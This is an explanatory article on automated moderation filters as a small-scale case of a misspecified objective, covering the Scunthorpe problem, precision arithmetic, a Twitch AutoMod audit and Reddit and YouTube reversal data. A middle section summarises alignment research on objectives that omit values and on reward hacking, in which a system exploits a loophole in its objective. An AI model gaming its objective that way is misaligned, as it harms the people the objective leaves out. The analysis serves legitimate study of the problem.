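# Automated moderation filters that silence legitimate speech: a small-scale case of a misspecified objective

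## What is an automated moderation filter, and what counts as a wrongful removal?

An automated moderation filter is any rule or model that removes, hides or holds a post, or restricts an account, without a person deciding first. Forums, social networks and chat services rely on these filters because their users post far more than staff or volunteers could read. Such filters predate today's platforms. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach recount in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that spam on Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, drove some users to experiment with filters. One of these, a program called Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation, got loose on the network by accident in 1993.

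Filters remove a great deal of spam, abuse and illegal material, but they also remove speech that breaks no rule. Software cannot directly measure harm or bad faith, so it measures something that tends to accompany them, such as a word, the age of an account or a statistical score. Sometimes what the filter measures doesn't match what it was meant to detect, and it acts on the measurement anyway. AI safety researchers call this kind of gap a "misspecified objective" and worry about it chiefly in systems far more capable than a forum's word list. Moderation filters show the problem on a scale small enough to examine, and there are thirty years of examples.

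### Scunthorpe and the word list

In April 1996, residents of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, could not open accounts with the American internet provider AOL. Its sign-up software rejected the town's name because the second to fifth letters spell an English obscenity. *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) reports that when one resident asked for an explanation, customer support said AOL now had its own spelling of the town. A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that the company had renamed the town Sconthorpe "in order not to cause offense" and that technicians were working to remove the block. Within days, readers of the RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum on the dangers of computer systems, pointed out that the new spelling contained a French vulgarity with the same meaning, and that "America" contains a Turkish vulgarity.

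Programmers came to call this type of error the Scunthorpe problem. It happens when the simplest kind of filter, which compares each post with a list of banned strings, is set to match substrings, meaning runs of letters anywhere in the text. Language Log's *Taboo toponymy*, a linguist's note on the case, describes substring searches as much more dangerous than searches for whole words. Moderators on the chat service Discord still have to choose between these settings. According to Discord's *Auto Moderation* documentation, a keyword can match the start of a word, the end of a word, a whole word, or any part of the message. Moderators can also keep an allow list of exceptions, but someone has to think to add words such as Scunthorpe.

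Matching only whole words fixes that error but leaves a harder one, in which a filter blocks a legitimate use of a banned word. A few months before the Scunthorpe affair, AOL banned the word "breast" from its public boards, then backed down after several days of protest by breast cancer patients, as the ACLU's *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995) reported. The same thing happens on Reddit, where volunteers moderate the communities and many use AutoModerator, a tool that acts on words and patterns they specify. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) describes users who wanted to discuss Donald Trump's remark about grabbing a woman's genitals. The tool flagged their posts for containing the offensive language they were discussing. Gorwa and colleagues likewise write that regular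 expressions, a standard notation for text patterns, can deal with a profanity embedded in an innocent word but miss most of the context that makes a word acceptable in one sentence and abusive in another.

### Other ways to reach a decision

Some filters don't check a post's content. An account-age or reputation gate blocks or holds posts from accounts that are too new or have too few points from other users (called "karma" on Reddit). Reddit has described these thresholds as "invisible barriers" for newcomers, in a statement that Social Media Today quoted in August 2026. A posting-rate limit caps how many posts an account can make in a given period, which stops spam programs but also stops people who answer many questions quickly. Moderators often combine conditions. For example, the documentation of the forum platform Scored includes a toy rule that removes a post if its title contains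 "yoda" but not "lemons" and its author's score is below 350.

Matching systems compare uploads with images and videos that people have already judged. The software turns each known item into a hash, a short string that works as a fingerprint, and checks new uploads against the stored hashes. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so platforms tend to use perceptual hashes, which record features such as corners and shapes and therefore survive cropping or a watermark. Matching can be very fast at scale. After the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook reported at least 1.5 million uploads of the attacker's video in the first 24 hours, of which it blocked about 1.2 million automatically before they appeared. But because similar inputs give similar perceptual hashes, the software can mistake an innocent image for a banned one, and Gorwa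 and colleagues note that a malicious user could cause such an error deliberately. Even a correct match shows only that two files have the same content, not why somebody posted the second one.

A trained classifier handles material that nobody has seen before. Its developers collect examples, people label them ("hate speech", "not hate speech"), and a learning algorithm finds statistical patterns that separate the two groups. The classifier then gives each new post a score, and the operator sets one or more thresholds above which the score triggers action. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that sent a post to a human reviewer at a moderate score and removed it only at a very high one.

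The newest kind of filter uses a general-purpose language model, which is given a written rule and judges whether a post violates it, rather than learning one category from labelled examples. Reddit's Rules Hub works this way. Reddit tested it in more than 700 communities, opened it to newly created ones in August 2026 and planned a wider release for later that year. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that the model assesses whether a post goes against the "intent" of a community's rule. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit expects Rules Hub and two companion tools to eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work.

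The operator decides separately what happens after a hit, and can attach almost any action to any kind of filter. The filter may delete the post, hold it until a moderator reviews it, hide it from some readers, or put a warning screen in front of it. Gorwa and colleagues call blocking and removal "hard" consequences and flagging or downranking "soft" ones. Penalties against accounts follow a separate scale, which in Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)* runs from a warning through suspensions of three and seven days to a permanent ban. A tool that only reports a post to moderators and leaves it visible in the meantime is not a filter in the sense used here, because a person still decides first. Rules Hub can therefore act as a filter in one community and only assist moderators in another, depending on a menu setting.

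### Counting the errors

A wrongful removal, or false positive, occurs when a filter deletes, hides or holds speech that does not break the rule it is meant to enforce. A missed violation, or false negative, is rule-breaking speech that the filter leaves up. Two often-confused rates describe wrongful removals. The false positive rate is the share of all legitimate posts that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the filter's removals that were correct. A filter can have a very low false positive rate and still have low precision, because the two rates are shares of different groups of posts.

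Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break the rules. Its filter catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly removes 2% of the rest.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The filter has made 979,200 correct decisions out of a million, so it is right about 98% of the time. Yet only 9,000 of its 28,800 removals were correct, a precision of about 31%. The other 19,800 removed posts were legitimate. Because legitimate posts outnumber the others by 99 to 1, wrongly removing 2% of them leads to more removals than correctly removing 90% of the posts that break the rules.

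In general, if *b* is the share of posts that break the rules (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *c* and *f* fixed, precision depends heavily on what share of a community's posts break the rules. On a heavily spammed forum where 10% of posts do, the filter's precision would be about 83%. In a quiet hobby group where one post in a thousand does, it would be about 4%. A developer who tests the same filter on a collection that is half abuse and half ordinary conversation will measure a much higher precision than either community would get.

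The operator can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. Suppose the filter requires more confidence before removing a post, so that it catches only 60% of violations and its false positive rate falls to 0.2%. It then makes 6,000 correct removals and 1,980 wrongful ones, which raises precision to about 75%, but it leaves up 4,000 rule-breaking posts instead of 1,000. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced a move in this direction in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg promised that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. Google engineer Matt Cutts, whom Smith quotes, defended the opposite choice. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because of three letters in "Sussex", and Cutts replied that people who switch SafeSearch on mostly accept some caution.

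A single number shows none of this. Kayyali warns that a company can tell a legislator its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures. In the example above, a filter that removed nothing would be 99% accurate.

### Legitimate by whose standard?

The table relies on someone knowing which posts are legitimate. In practice people use at least three different tests for this, and a count of wrongful removals means little without knowing which test was used.

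The broadest test of whether a post is legitimate is whether it is legal in the country concerned. Most platforms forbid much that the law allows, so a second test is whether the post follows the platform's own rules. Some platforms, such as Reddit, also let each community set its own rules, separate from the platform-wide rules that Reddit's employees enforce. The practical test there is whether the community's moderators would accept the post if they looked at it.

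In October 2026, for example, the moderators of Reddit's r/opensource community, where programmers share software whose code anyone may use, announced a ban on AI-generated projects, along with requirements for a project's age, number of contributors and existing audience. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026), a critical commentary, observes that a developer working alone can maintain useful software for years and still not meet these requirements. Such a developer's post announcing a new release is lawful and contains none of the harassment or incitement that Reddit prohibits everywhere, but the community's announced rules require its removal. (Reddit's platform-wide rules also tell users to follow community rules, so whether the post complies with the former depends partly on whether it complies with the latter.) After a backlash, the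 moderators promised to revisit the policy and spoke of exceptions, so a human reviewer might keep the same post even though the written rule says to remove it.

Whether a removal is wrongful should be judged by the standard the filter is meant to enforce. That standard is the moderators' judgement for a community's AutoModerator settings, and Meta's policy for a classifier that runs across all of Facebook. Removing a post is not wrongful merely because the post was legal.

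Researchers tend to use the moderators' test, partly because moderators leave a record. *ModSandbox* (2022) notes that when AutoModerator removes a post in error, moderators either approve it by hand or rewrite the rule afterwards. Approval by hand is a very direct sign of a wrongful removal, but it reflects only one moderator's judgment. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement in Reddit's moderation records, treats the last moderator action on a post as the correct one. This is a reasonable convention, but it would mislead wherever the last moderator was mistaken or nobody reviewed the post a second time.

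### Misspecified filters, random errors and harsh rules

A proxy is a measurable feature or score that stands in for the thing an operator cares about. Robert Peck, who moderates two very large picture communities on Reddit, told MIT Technology Review that automated spam accounts often use parentheses, and that he can have AutoModerator look for the pattern. Parentheses are harmless in themselves, but they are easy to detect and appear in spam often enough to be a useful signal. Misspecification is a gap between the objective that people build into a system and the one that its operators, or the people it acts on, intend. Every proxy creates some gap of this kind, and how much it matters depends on how many legitimate posts the proxy catches.

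Two other things produce removals that look the same to the person who posted. One is random error. A classifier with a threshold of 0.80 may give one harmless joke a score of 0.79 and a nearly identical joke 0.81, for no reason that anyone could state. Such errors are scattered, and better training data or a slightly higher threshold will reduce them. A misspecified filter, however, makes the same mistake repeatedly. In 2016, twenty years after AOL's similar mistake, Facebook refused to let the band October Drift pay to promote posts about a concert in Scunthorpe. The Independent's *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them* reports that the company let the posts through when the band appealed but kept blocking the town's name. No threshold would have fixed this, because the name does contain the forbidden letters, so the filter would have had to measure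 something else.

The other is a harsh rule that the filter applies correctly. A developer whom r/opensource turns away for having too few contributors has a complaint against the moderators who wrote the requirement, not the software. A rough way to tell the cases apart is to show the removed post to whoever is responsible for the rule. When AOL learned that its filter was blocking "Scunthorpe", it began working to lift the block, a sign that it had not meant to block the name. If the operator instead confirms that the rule was meant to remove the post, the policy is strict, though it may have other faults.

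That test gives an awkward result for the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr". Meta forbids praise of people it has designated as dangerous, and it presumed that calling such a person "shaheed" always counted as praise. It made no exception for news reports or neutral discussion, so a filter that deleted a reporter's post for using the word this way was enforcing the rule as written. But the word has several meanings, and some of them imply no approval. Meta conceded to the Oversight Board, which it funds but which reviews its content decisions independently, that it might be removing significant amounts of speech not intended as praise. It also thought that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board called for an end to the blanket ban in March 2024. That July, Jewish Insider's *Meta to end ban of word ‘shaheed’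 after year-long review* (2024) reported that Meta would end the ban and remove such posts only if they broke another rule or carried one of three signals of violence, such as a picture of a weapon.

In this case the proxy was in the written rule, not in the software that enforced it. The removals were correct under that rule, harsh as it was. But many were mistakes given the purpose Meta stated for the policy, and Meta accepted this, so misspecification seems the better description. The choice of standard affects statistics on wrongful removals, because an audit of Meta's filters against the written rule would have counted none of those deletions as errors.

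## What does the filter measure in place of harm?

Most proxies for harm begin as reasonable guesses. Somebody designing a filter notices that much of the abuse on a platform contains slurs and concludes that a slur is good evidence of abuse. That is true of the posts the designer looked at, but the filter acts on every post, including many unlike those. When a teacher explains where a slur came from, or a user quotes a slur that a stranger sent her, a filter that looks only for the word treats the post as abuse. The same filter misses a politely worded post saying that a certain ethnic group belongs in prison.

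The errors therefore gather in the places where the feature and the harm come apart.

| | Post contains the slur | Post does not contain the slur |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Correct removal | Missed violation |
| Harmless | Wrongful removal | Correctly left up |

Using slurs as a proxy for harm produces both kinds of error, and the operator can't trade one for the other just by adjusting the filter's sensitivity. Greater sensitivity to slurs won't catch the polite bigot, and reducing it enough to allow the teacher's post would also allow abusive posts that contain the same word. To reduce both errors at once, the operator has to measure something else, such as how the sentence uses the word.

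### An audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to flag suspect messages and holds them until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Streamers set its strictness on a five-point scale, from no filtering to maximum. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod's misogyny filter and its filters for hatred based on disability, on sex, sexuality and gender, and on race, ethnicity and religion.

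The researchers opened channels with no other viewers so that bystanders wouldn't see the messages. One bot sent messages, another recorded which of them appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's notices of what it had held and why. The researchers drew more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets and sent about 300,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team created 30 accounts.

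With the filters at their strictest setting, the results were as follows.

| Dataset | What it contains | Hateful messages caught | Benign messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, counted as hateful only if every annotator found them offensive | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Messages that trained annotators wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
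| ToxiGen | Statements about minority groups written by the language model GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter posts from hate communities and their followers that express hatred indirectly | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

On the Implicit Hate Corpus, 94% of the hateful messages got through. The 16% in the last column is a poor guide to ordinary chat because much of it comes from DynaHate, whose writers were trying to cause mistakes. Some of the "benign" posts in the first row also offended some of the annotators.

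To find out what AutoMod was reacting to, Shukla and colleagues had a language model check its errors for swear words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained none, while nearly 73% of the benign DynaHate messages it blocked contained one. This was only a correlation, so they also took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had let through, confirmed by hand that none contained a slur, and replaced each mention of a group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

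The researchers then tested the reverse case, acceptable sentences that contain sensitive phrases. Twitch's guidelines allow people to use otherwise forbidden words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when the intent is clear. The researchers picked 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, and had the language model GPT-4o write ten sentences using each one in an educational, empowering or neutral way, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting ("Some Filtering") and 98.5% at the maximum. Under Twitch's own rules, these removals were wrong. The rates measure how AutoMod handles the bottom left cell of the first table, not harmless messages in general, because the researchers chose phrases likely to trigger it.

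Making the filter stricter caught little more veiled hatred. Between the middle setting and the maximum, the share of hateful messages it caught in the Implicit Hate Corpus rose from 6.31% to 6.42%, while the share of harmless test sentences it blocked rose by nine percentage points. A streamer can add a sensitive phrase to an allow list, but that also lets through hateful messages that use it.

AutoMod also judged each message separately. When the team sent 100 hateful messages, it blocked 35, and when they mixed the same messages with 100 benign ones, it blocked the same 35. It would presumably ignore earlier messages showing that a reply is a joke between friends, although the researchers did not simulate real dialogue. They tested only English text on one platform, but they cite a concurrent audit by Hartmann and colleagues of moderation services that developers can plug into their own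 sites. Most of those services also missed implicit hate and blocked educational speech and replies to hate.

### The threshold that suits the operator

Better measurement would fix many of these errors, but a platform could measure well and still remove too much. Even if a classifier gave each post a perfectly calibrated probability *p* of breaking the rules, so that exactly 30% of the posts scored at 0.3 broke them, the operator would still have to choose a threshold for removal. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the best threshold from the losses assigned to false positives and false negatives.

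Let *cFP* be the cost of removing a legitimate post and *cFN* the cost of leaving up a violation, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A post with score *p* is legitimate with probability 1 − *p*, so removing it costs (1 − *p*) × *cFP* on average. Leaving it up costs *p* × *cFN* on average. Removal is the cheaper choice when

(1 − *p*) × *cFP* < *p* × *cFN*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *cFP* / (*cFP* + *cFN*).

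The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of false positives that are four times as bad as false negatives, which puts the threshold at 0.8. If both errors are given a weight of 10, the threshold is 0.5, and the operator removes whatever is more likely than not to break the rules.

Now suppose that silencing a legitimate speaker still does 10 units of damage, but the operator bears only 1 of them and the speaker bears the rest. The best threshold for the operator is now 1 / (1 + 10), or about 0.09, so the operator does better by removing a post that is 90% likely to be innocent. Of 100 posts that each score 0.2, 20 break the rules and 80 do not.

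| | Leave all 100 up | Remove all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the operator | 200 | 80 |
| Cost to everyone | 200 | 800 |

The operator removes all 100, saving itself 120 units and adding 600 to the total. Every probability from the classifier was right, so retraining it would not help.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still remove harmless posts. If 60% of the posts containing a certain slur are abusive, a classifier that scores each of them at 0.6 is perfectly calibrated for those posts. At a threshold of 0.5, it removes them all, including the 40% that are harmless.

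Wu (2011), in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, gives reasons to think that operators feel little of the speaker's loss. People post to build a reputation, warn others, get revenge or simply express themselves, and the platform gets none of these benefits. It earns advertising revenue from users' posts in general, but that revenue hardly depends on any one post. When a post carries a legal risk, the platform therefore loses little or nothing by deleting it, while the speaker loses everything the post was worth to them.

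The law can widen the gap between what a filter measures and actual harm. Germany's NetzDG statute threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove "obviously" unlawful content within 24 hours of a notice. Keller, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, expects laws of this kind to make over-removal more common. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) similarly argues that European regulators push platforms to remove content broadly, then offer people whose posts were wrongly removed little more than a chance to argue with the platform individually.

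Some scholars whom Wu cites expect market discipline to restrain platforms, because users who lose posts will leave or complain publicly. Wu doubts that this is enough, since users often have little choice of platform and little information about what it removes. Victims of harassment, like silenced speakers, suffer harm that operators don't feel. If an operator feels a tenth of the damage from each kind of error, the ratio is unchanged and the threshold returns to 0.5. An operator that felt more of the speaker's loss than of the victim's would leave up too much. The formula predicts over-removal only where missed violations hurt the operator more, relative to the harm they cause, than wrongful removals do. That seems likely under a statute like NetzDG but much less certain on a lightly regulated platform that depends on engagement.

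The same imbalance can remove the reason to pay for human review. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) extends the threshold rule, in an example about predicting heart failure, to cases where a person can check a prediction at a cost. Applied to moderation, with a loss of 10 for either error and a cost of 2 for an error-free review, the rule is to leave up posts scoring below 0.2, remove those above 0.8 and have a person check the rest. If the operator bears only 1 of the 10 units lost to a wrongful removal, review would cost 2 to avoid a loss of at most 1. The operator therefore skips review, and the filter removes everything above 0.09.

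### Objectives that leave something out

The operator in this example gives too little weight to one bad outcome. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studied a more general problem, in which a machine pursues an objective that entirely omits some of the things a person values.

In their model, the person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. A resource constraint links the attributes, so past a certain point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. The machine raises its score as far as the constraint permits, and that score is its only connection to what the person wants.

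If this process settles anywhere, it provably settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources on an attribute that counts towards the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system as an example. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the system maximises only the sum of advertising revenue and engagement quality, and nothing can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two drop to zero and total utility is about 14. In the version the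 researchers simulated, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

An attribute's lowest value may be tolerable, so a second theorem gives the conditions for real damage. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the machine eventually drives the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes.

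A moderation filter meets some of these assumptions and not others.

| Assumption | Does a moderation filter meet it? |
|---|---|
| The objective omits something people value | Yes, if the operator counts missed violations and ignores lost speech |
| Gains on the objective eventually come at the expense of what it omits | Mostly. With a given classifier, catching more violations means removing more legitimate posts, though a better classifier can improve both |
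| Optimisation continues to the limit | No. The filter applies a fixed rule, and the people who adjust it stop well short |
| The omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh any gain | Only within limits. At worst, the filter removes every post |
| The objective stays the same | No. Operators can change it whenever they like |
| The person who sets the objective bears the loss | Often not. Much of it falls on the speakers |

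The second theorem therefore gives no reason to expect unlimited damage from a forum's word list. The first result does have a counterpart in moderation. An operator who gave no weight to wrongful removals would set *cFP* to zero. The threshold would then be zero, and the filter would remove every post with any chance of breaking a rule. No operator does this, because an empty forum has no readers or advertisers. But total activity hardly changes when a filter silences one small group of users, so tracking it protects only the overall volume of speech.

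Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can avoid the bad outcome by checking the state of the world at regular intervals and either giving the machine a new objective, made up of whatever they currently care about most, or switching it off. If the machine works slowly enough between checks and wastes no resources, every round leaves the person better off. Moderators can already change a filter's objective by editing its word list. In the model, however, the person sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the objective omits, so a moderator who never sees the wrongful removals cannot follow the procedure. Their other remedy is to forbid the machine to alter any omitted attribute. Applied to a filter, this remedy assumes that the filter can already leave legitimate speech alone, which is the problem it is meant to solve.

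The last row of the table may matter most. In the model, the person who suffers can also change the objective and has a strong reason to do so. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses a wider definition, under which an AI system is misaligned when it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans". *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise treats alignment as a problem with several principals, the people on whose behalf a system acts. If the speakers are among the relevant humans, a filter can do exactly what its operator wants and still be misaligned.

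Moderation filters are far from the worst cases of a misspecified objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, are benign and that designers can typically correct the objective. In the paper's formal model, catastrophe takes extraordinary competence and comes from objectives that reward outcomes in the world. Developers train a typical moderation classifier to reproduce people's labels, one post at a time, so it has neither the competence nor that kind of objective.

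### Where Goodhart's law applies

People often summarise this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law covers several mechanisms, and only some of them apply to a filter. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

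The "regressional" variety arises whenever a threshold is applied to an imperfect score. Each score reflects both harm and error, so the posts above the threshold include a disproportionate number that scored high because of error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the severity of the problem depends on how the errors are distributed, using a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus noise. When the noise follows a normal distribution, the effect is weak. When very large errors are common enough, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores, so that pushing for an even higher score makes things worse. A harmless post that scores very high because it contains a slur is an example of a large error. Whether AutoMod has reached that point is unknown, because the Twitch audit recorded its decisions but not its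 scores.

In the "extremal" variety of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. An insulting post might contain one slur while a careful history of racist language might contain thirty, so a filter that counts slurs would rank the history as the worst post on the site.

The "adversarial" variety, in which users who know the word list respell their insults, depends on how people react to the filter. So does most of the "causal" variety, in which the operator's actions change what the measure means. In one causal case, though, users don't need to react. An operator who judges a filter by the number of appeals could bring that number to zero by removing the appeal button, without correcting any errors.

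*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, stresses that not every proxy is harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real target. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures it will face. For a slur filter, that would mean testing it on text from support groups and history lessons as well as on abuse.

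### Does a word list optimise anything?

Goodhart's law and the theorem are both about optimisation, but a hand-written word list compares strings and doesn't optimise anything. Nobody needs Goodhart's law to explain why AOL's sign-up software rejected Scunthorpe, because the gap between obscenity and a run of letters was there from the day someone wrote the list.

Moderators keep changing their lists, though. A moderator adds a word after seeing an abusive post that got through. When a user complains about a removal, the moderator adds an exception or decides that the complaint isn't worth the trouble. The moderator keeps edits that seem to help and reverses those that cause an outcry. Over a few years of such choices, the moderator optimises the list using the complaints and measures that reach them. AOL reversed its decision on "breast" and Facebook released October Drift's posts in response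 to errors they had heard about.

A moderator who cares about speakers can still set a bad threshold. Suppose she considers wrongful removals and missed violations equally serious, and adjusts a classifier's threshold to minimise the errors she knows of. Readers report half of the missed violations, but only one in 20 of the people wrongly silenced gets in touch. In her records, a wrongful removal then carries a weight of 0.05 and a missed violation a weight of 0.5, so the best threshold on those figures is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. The operator who felt a tenth of the speaker's loss arrived at the same threshold. The reporting rates are invented, but the equivalence holds for any rates, because unreported errors affect the threshold in the same way as errors the moderator doesn't care about.

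An operator can therefore shift the threshold by measuring more. Meta now tracks what it calls false positive volume, an estimate of how many enforcement mistakes it makes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* page explains that these mistakes can erode trust and create frustration, and that the figure helps the company identify changes to its automated systems that have increased them. The page also warns that the number of mistakes can rise while precision stays the same, because the company is acting on more content. An engineer who tracked only precision would miss that increase.

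## How often is legitimate speech removed?

Published figures on the removal of legitimate speech range from less than 0.1% to 99.7%, largely because people have counted different things. The same mistakes can look a hundred times more common as a share of a company's removals than as a share of everything its users post. The number of mistakes is also uncertain, because a wrongful removal is counted only if somebody rechecks the post. That person is usually another moderator on a forum, but on a large platform may be an employee handling an appeal or a reviewer checking a sample of removals.

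### Reversals in Reddit's moderation logs

For forums, the most detailed evidence comes from *The Gray Area*, which covers 24 Reddit communities over five years. These communities had invited a bot that republishes their moderation log, a record of actions by moderators and automated tools. From these logs, the researchers kept 4.27 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment. They counted an account as a bot if its name contained a string such as "auto" or "bot". By that test, 67 bots made 44% of the decisions and 783 people made the rest.

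A case was disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on the same comment. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last. In 93% of those sequences, the bot removed the comment and a person then approved it. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. Human moderators in these disputes approved comments about twice as often as they removed them.

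Many of the bots' errors came from keyword filters. AutoModerator removed a comment whose writer called himself a "fellow europoor" (a joking term for a European with little money) because "europoor" was on its list of racist terms. A moderator reversed the removal. AutoModerator also removed a comment about people who were "too entrenched in education" because a filter enforcing a ban on transgender topics matched the letters "tren", another instance of the Scunthorpe problem. Moderators rarely disputed removals for spam or formatting, where rules such as a minimum comment length leave little to interpret.

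The study also reports that 46% of disputed cases involve a bot. This is hard to reconcile with the 87%, since every sequence that starts with a bot involves one. The 46% comes from counts of actions and the 87% from counts of sequences, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because disputes between people would have to average more than 25 actions each. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the 46% may be the bots' share of the actions in disputed cases. When a bot removes a comment and a person restores it, the bot has taken half of the actions, so a log made up mostly of such pairs would give a figure close to 46%.

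Some of the reversals may not be corrections. Almost 40% of the comments entered the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If a bot takes down a thread of 300 comments and a moderator later restores it, the log can show 300 reversals, although the bot never judged the comments individually. The researchers excluded these comments from their analysis of moderators' reasons, but they do not mention excluding them from their count of reversals. However, a language model they trained could predict the final decision more easily in disputes that involved bots than in disputes between people, which suggests that many of the bots' mistakes were fairly obvious.

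The log doesn't contain enough information to turn these figures into an error rate for AutoModerator. Calculating precision would require knowing how many of the undisputed removals were correct, and a removal can go undisputed because nobody checked it. In political communities, for example, filters for words such as "idiot" removed comments like "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", and moderators rarely reversed these removals. They may have wanted the word gone in any context, or they may never have seen the comments. A false positive rate would be even harder to calculate, because most legitimate comments never appear in the log.

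The 24 communities are also unusual because they chose to publish their logs and most discuss politics or other controversial subjects. Their moderators may therefore disagree more, or check their bots more carefully, than moderators elsewhere. The researchers discarded everything after 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to exclude the effects of language models, so their results describe an older generation of filters.

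### What uploaders contest

Large platforms publish how often people appealed the removal of their posts and how often the company reversed the removal. YouTube's figures for 2020 are old, but they show what happened when a platform suddenly relied much more on its filters. Normally, its software flagged videos and people checked many of them before YouTube acted. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos every quarter.

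When the pandemic kept reviewers at home, YouTube could either limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle or let software remove more videos without human review. It chose the second, knowing this would take down some videos that broke no rule. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy.

YouTube removed just over 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, a record for one quarter. The company said this was more than double the previous quarter's total, while The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) put it at nearly double. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Appeals and reinstatements also rose.

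| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

The doubling of the last figure suggests that the filters were making more mistakes, but gives little indication of how many. The 161,000 reinstated videos were about 1.4% of all removals. That would be the error rate if every user whose video was wrongly removed had appealed and won. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate would be about 50%. The true rate is probably in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, but many with a good case never do. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the data can't narrow the range much.

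YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for videos that its software had removed without human review. This gave uploaders less reason to appeal. The Verge Today noted that some of the videos YouTube reinstated in the second quarter came from earlier appeals.

Copyright claims are far more numerous. YouTube's Content ID system matches uploads against material registered by approved rightsholders, mostly without anyone checking the match. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that claims rose by 14% that year and that 4,454 rightsholders used the system. In more than 90% of cases, the rightsholder left the video up and collected its advertising revenue. These claims may cost uploaders money but don't silence them, so most of Content ID's activity falls outside this report's definition of a filter.

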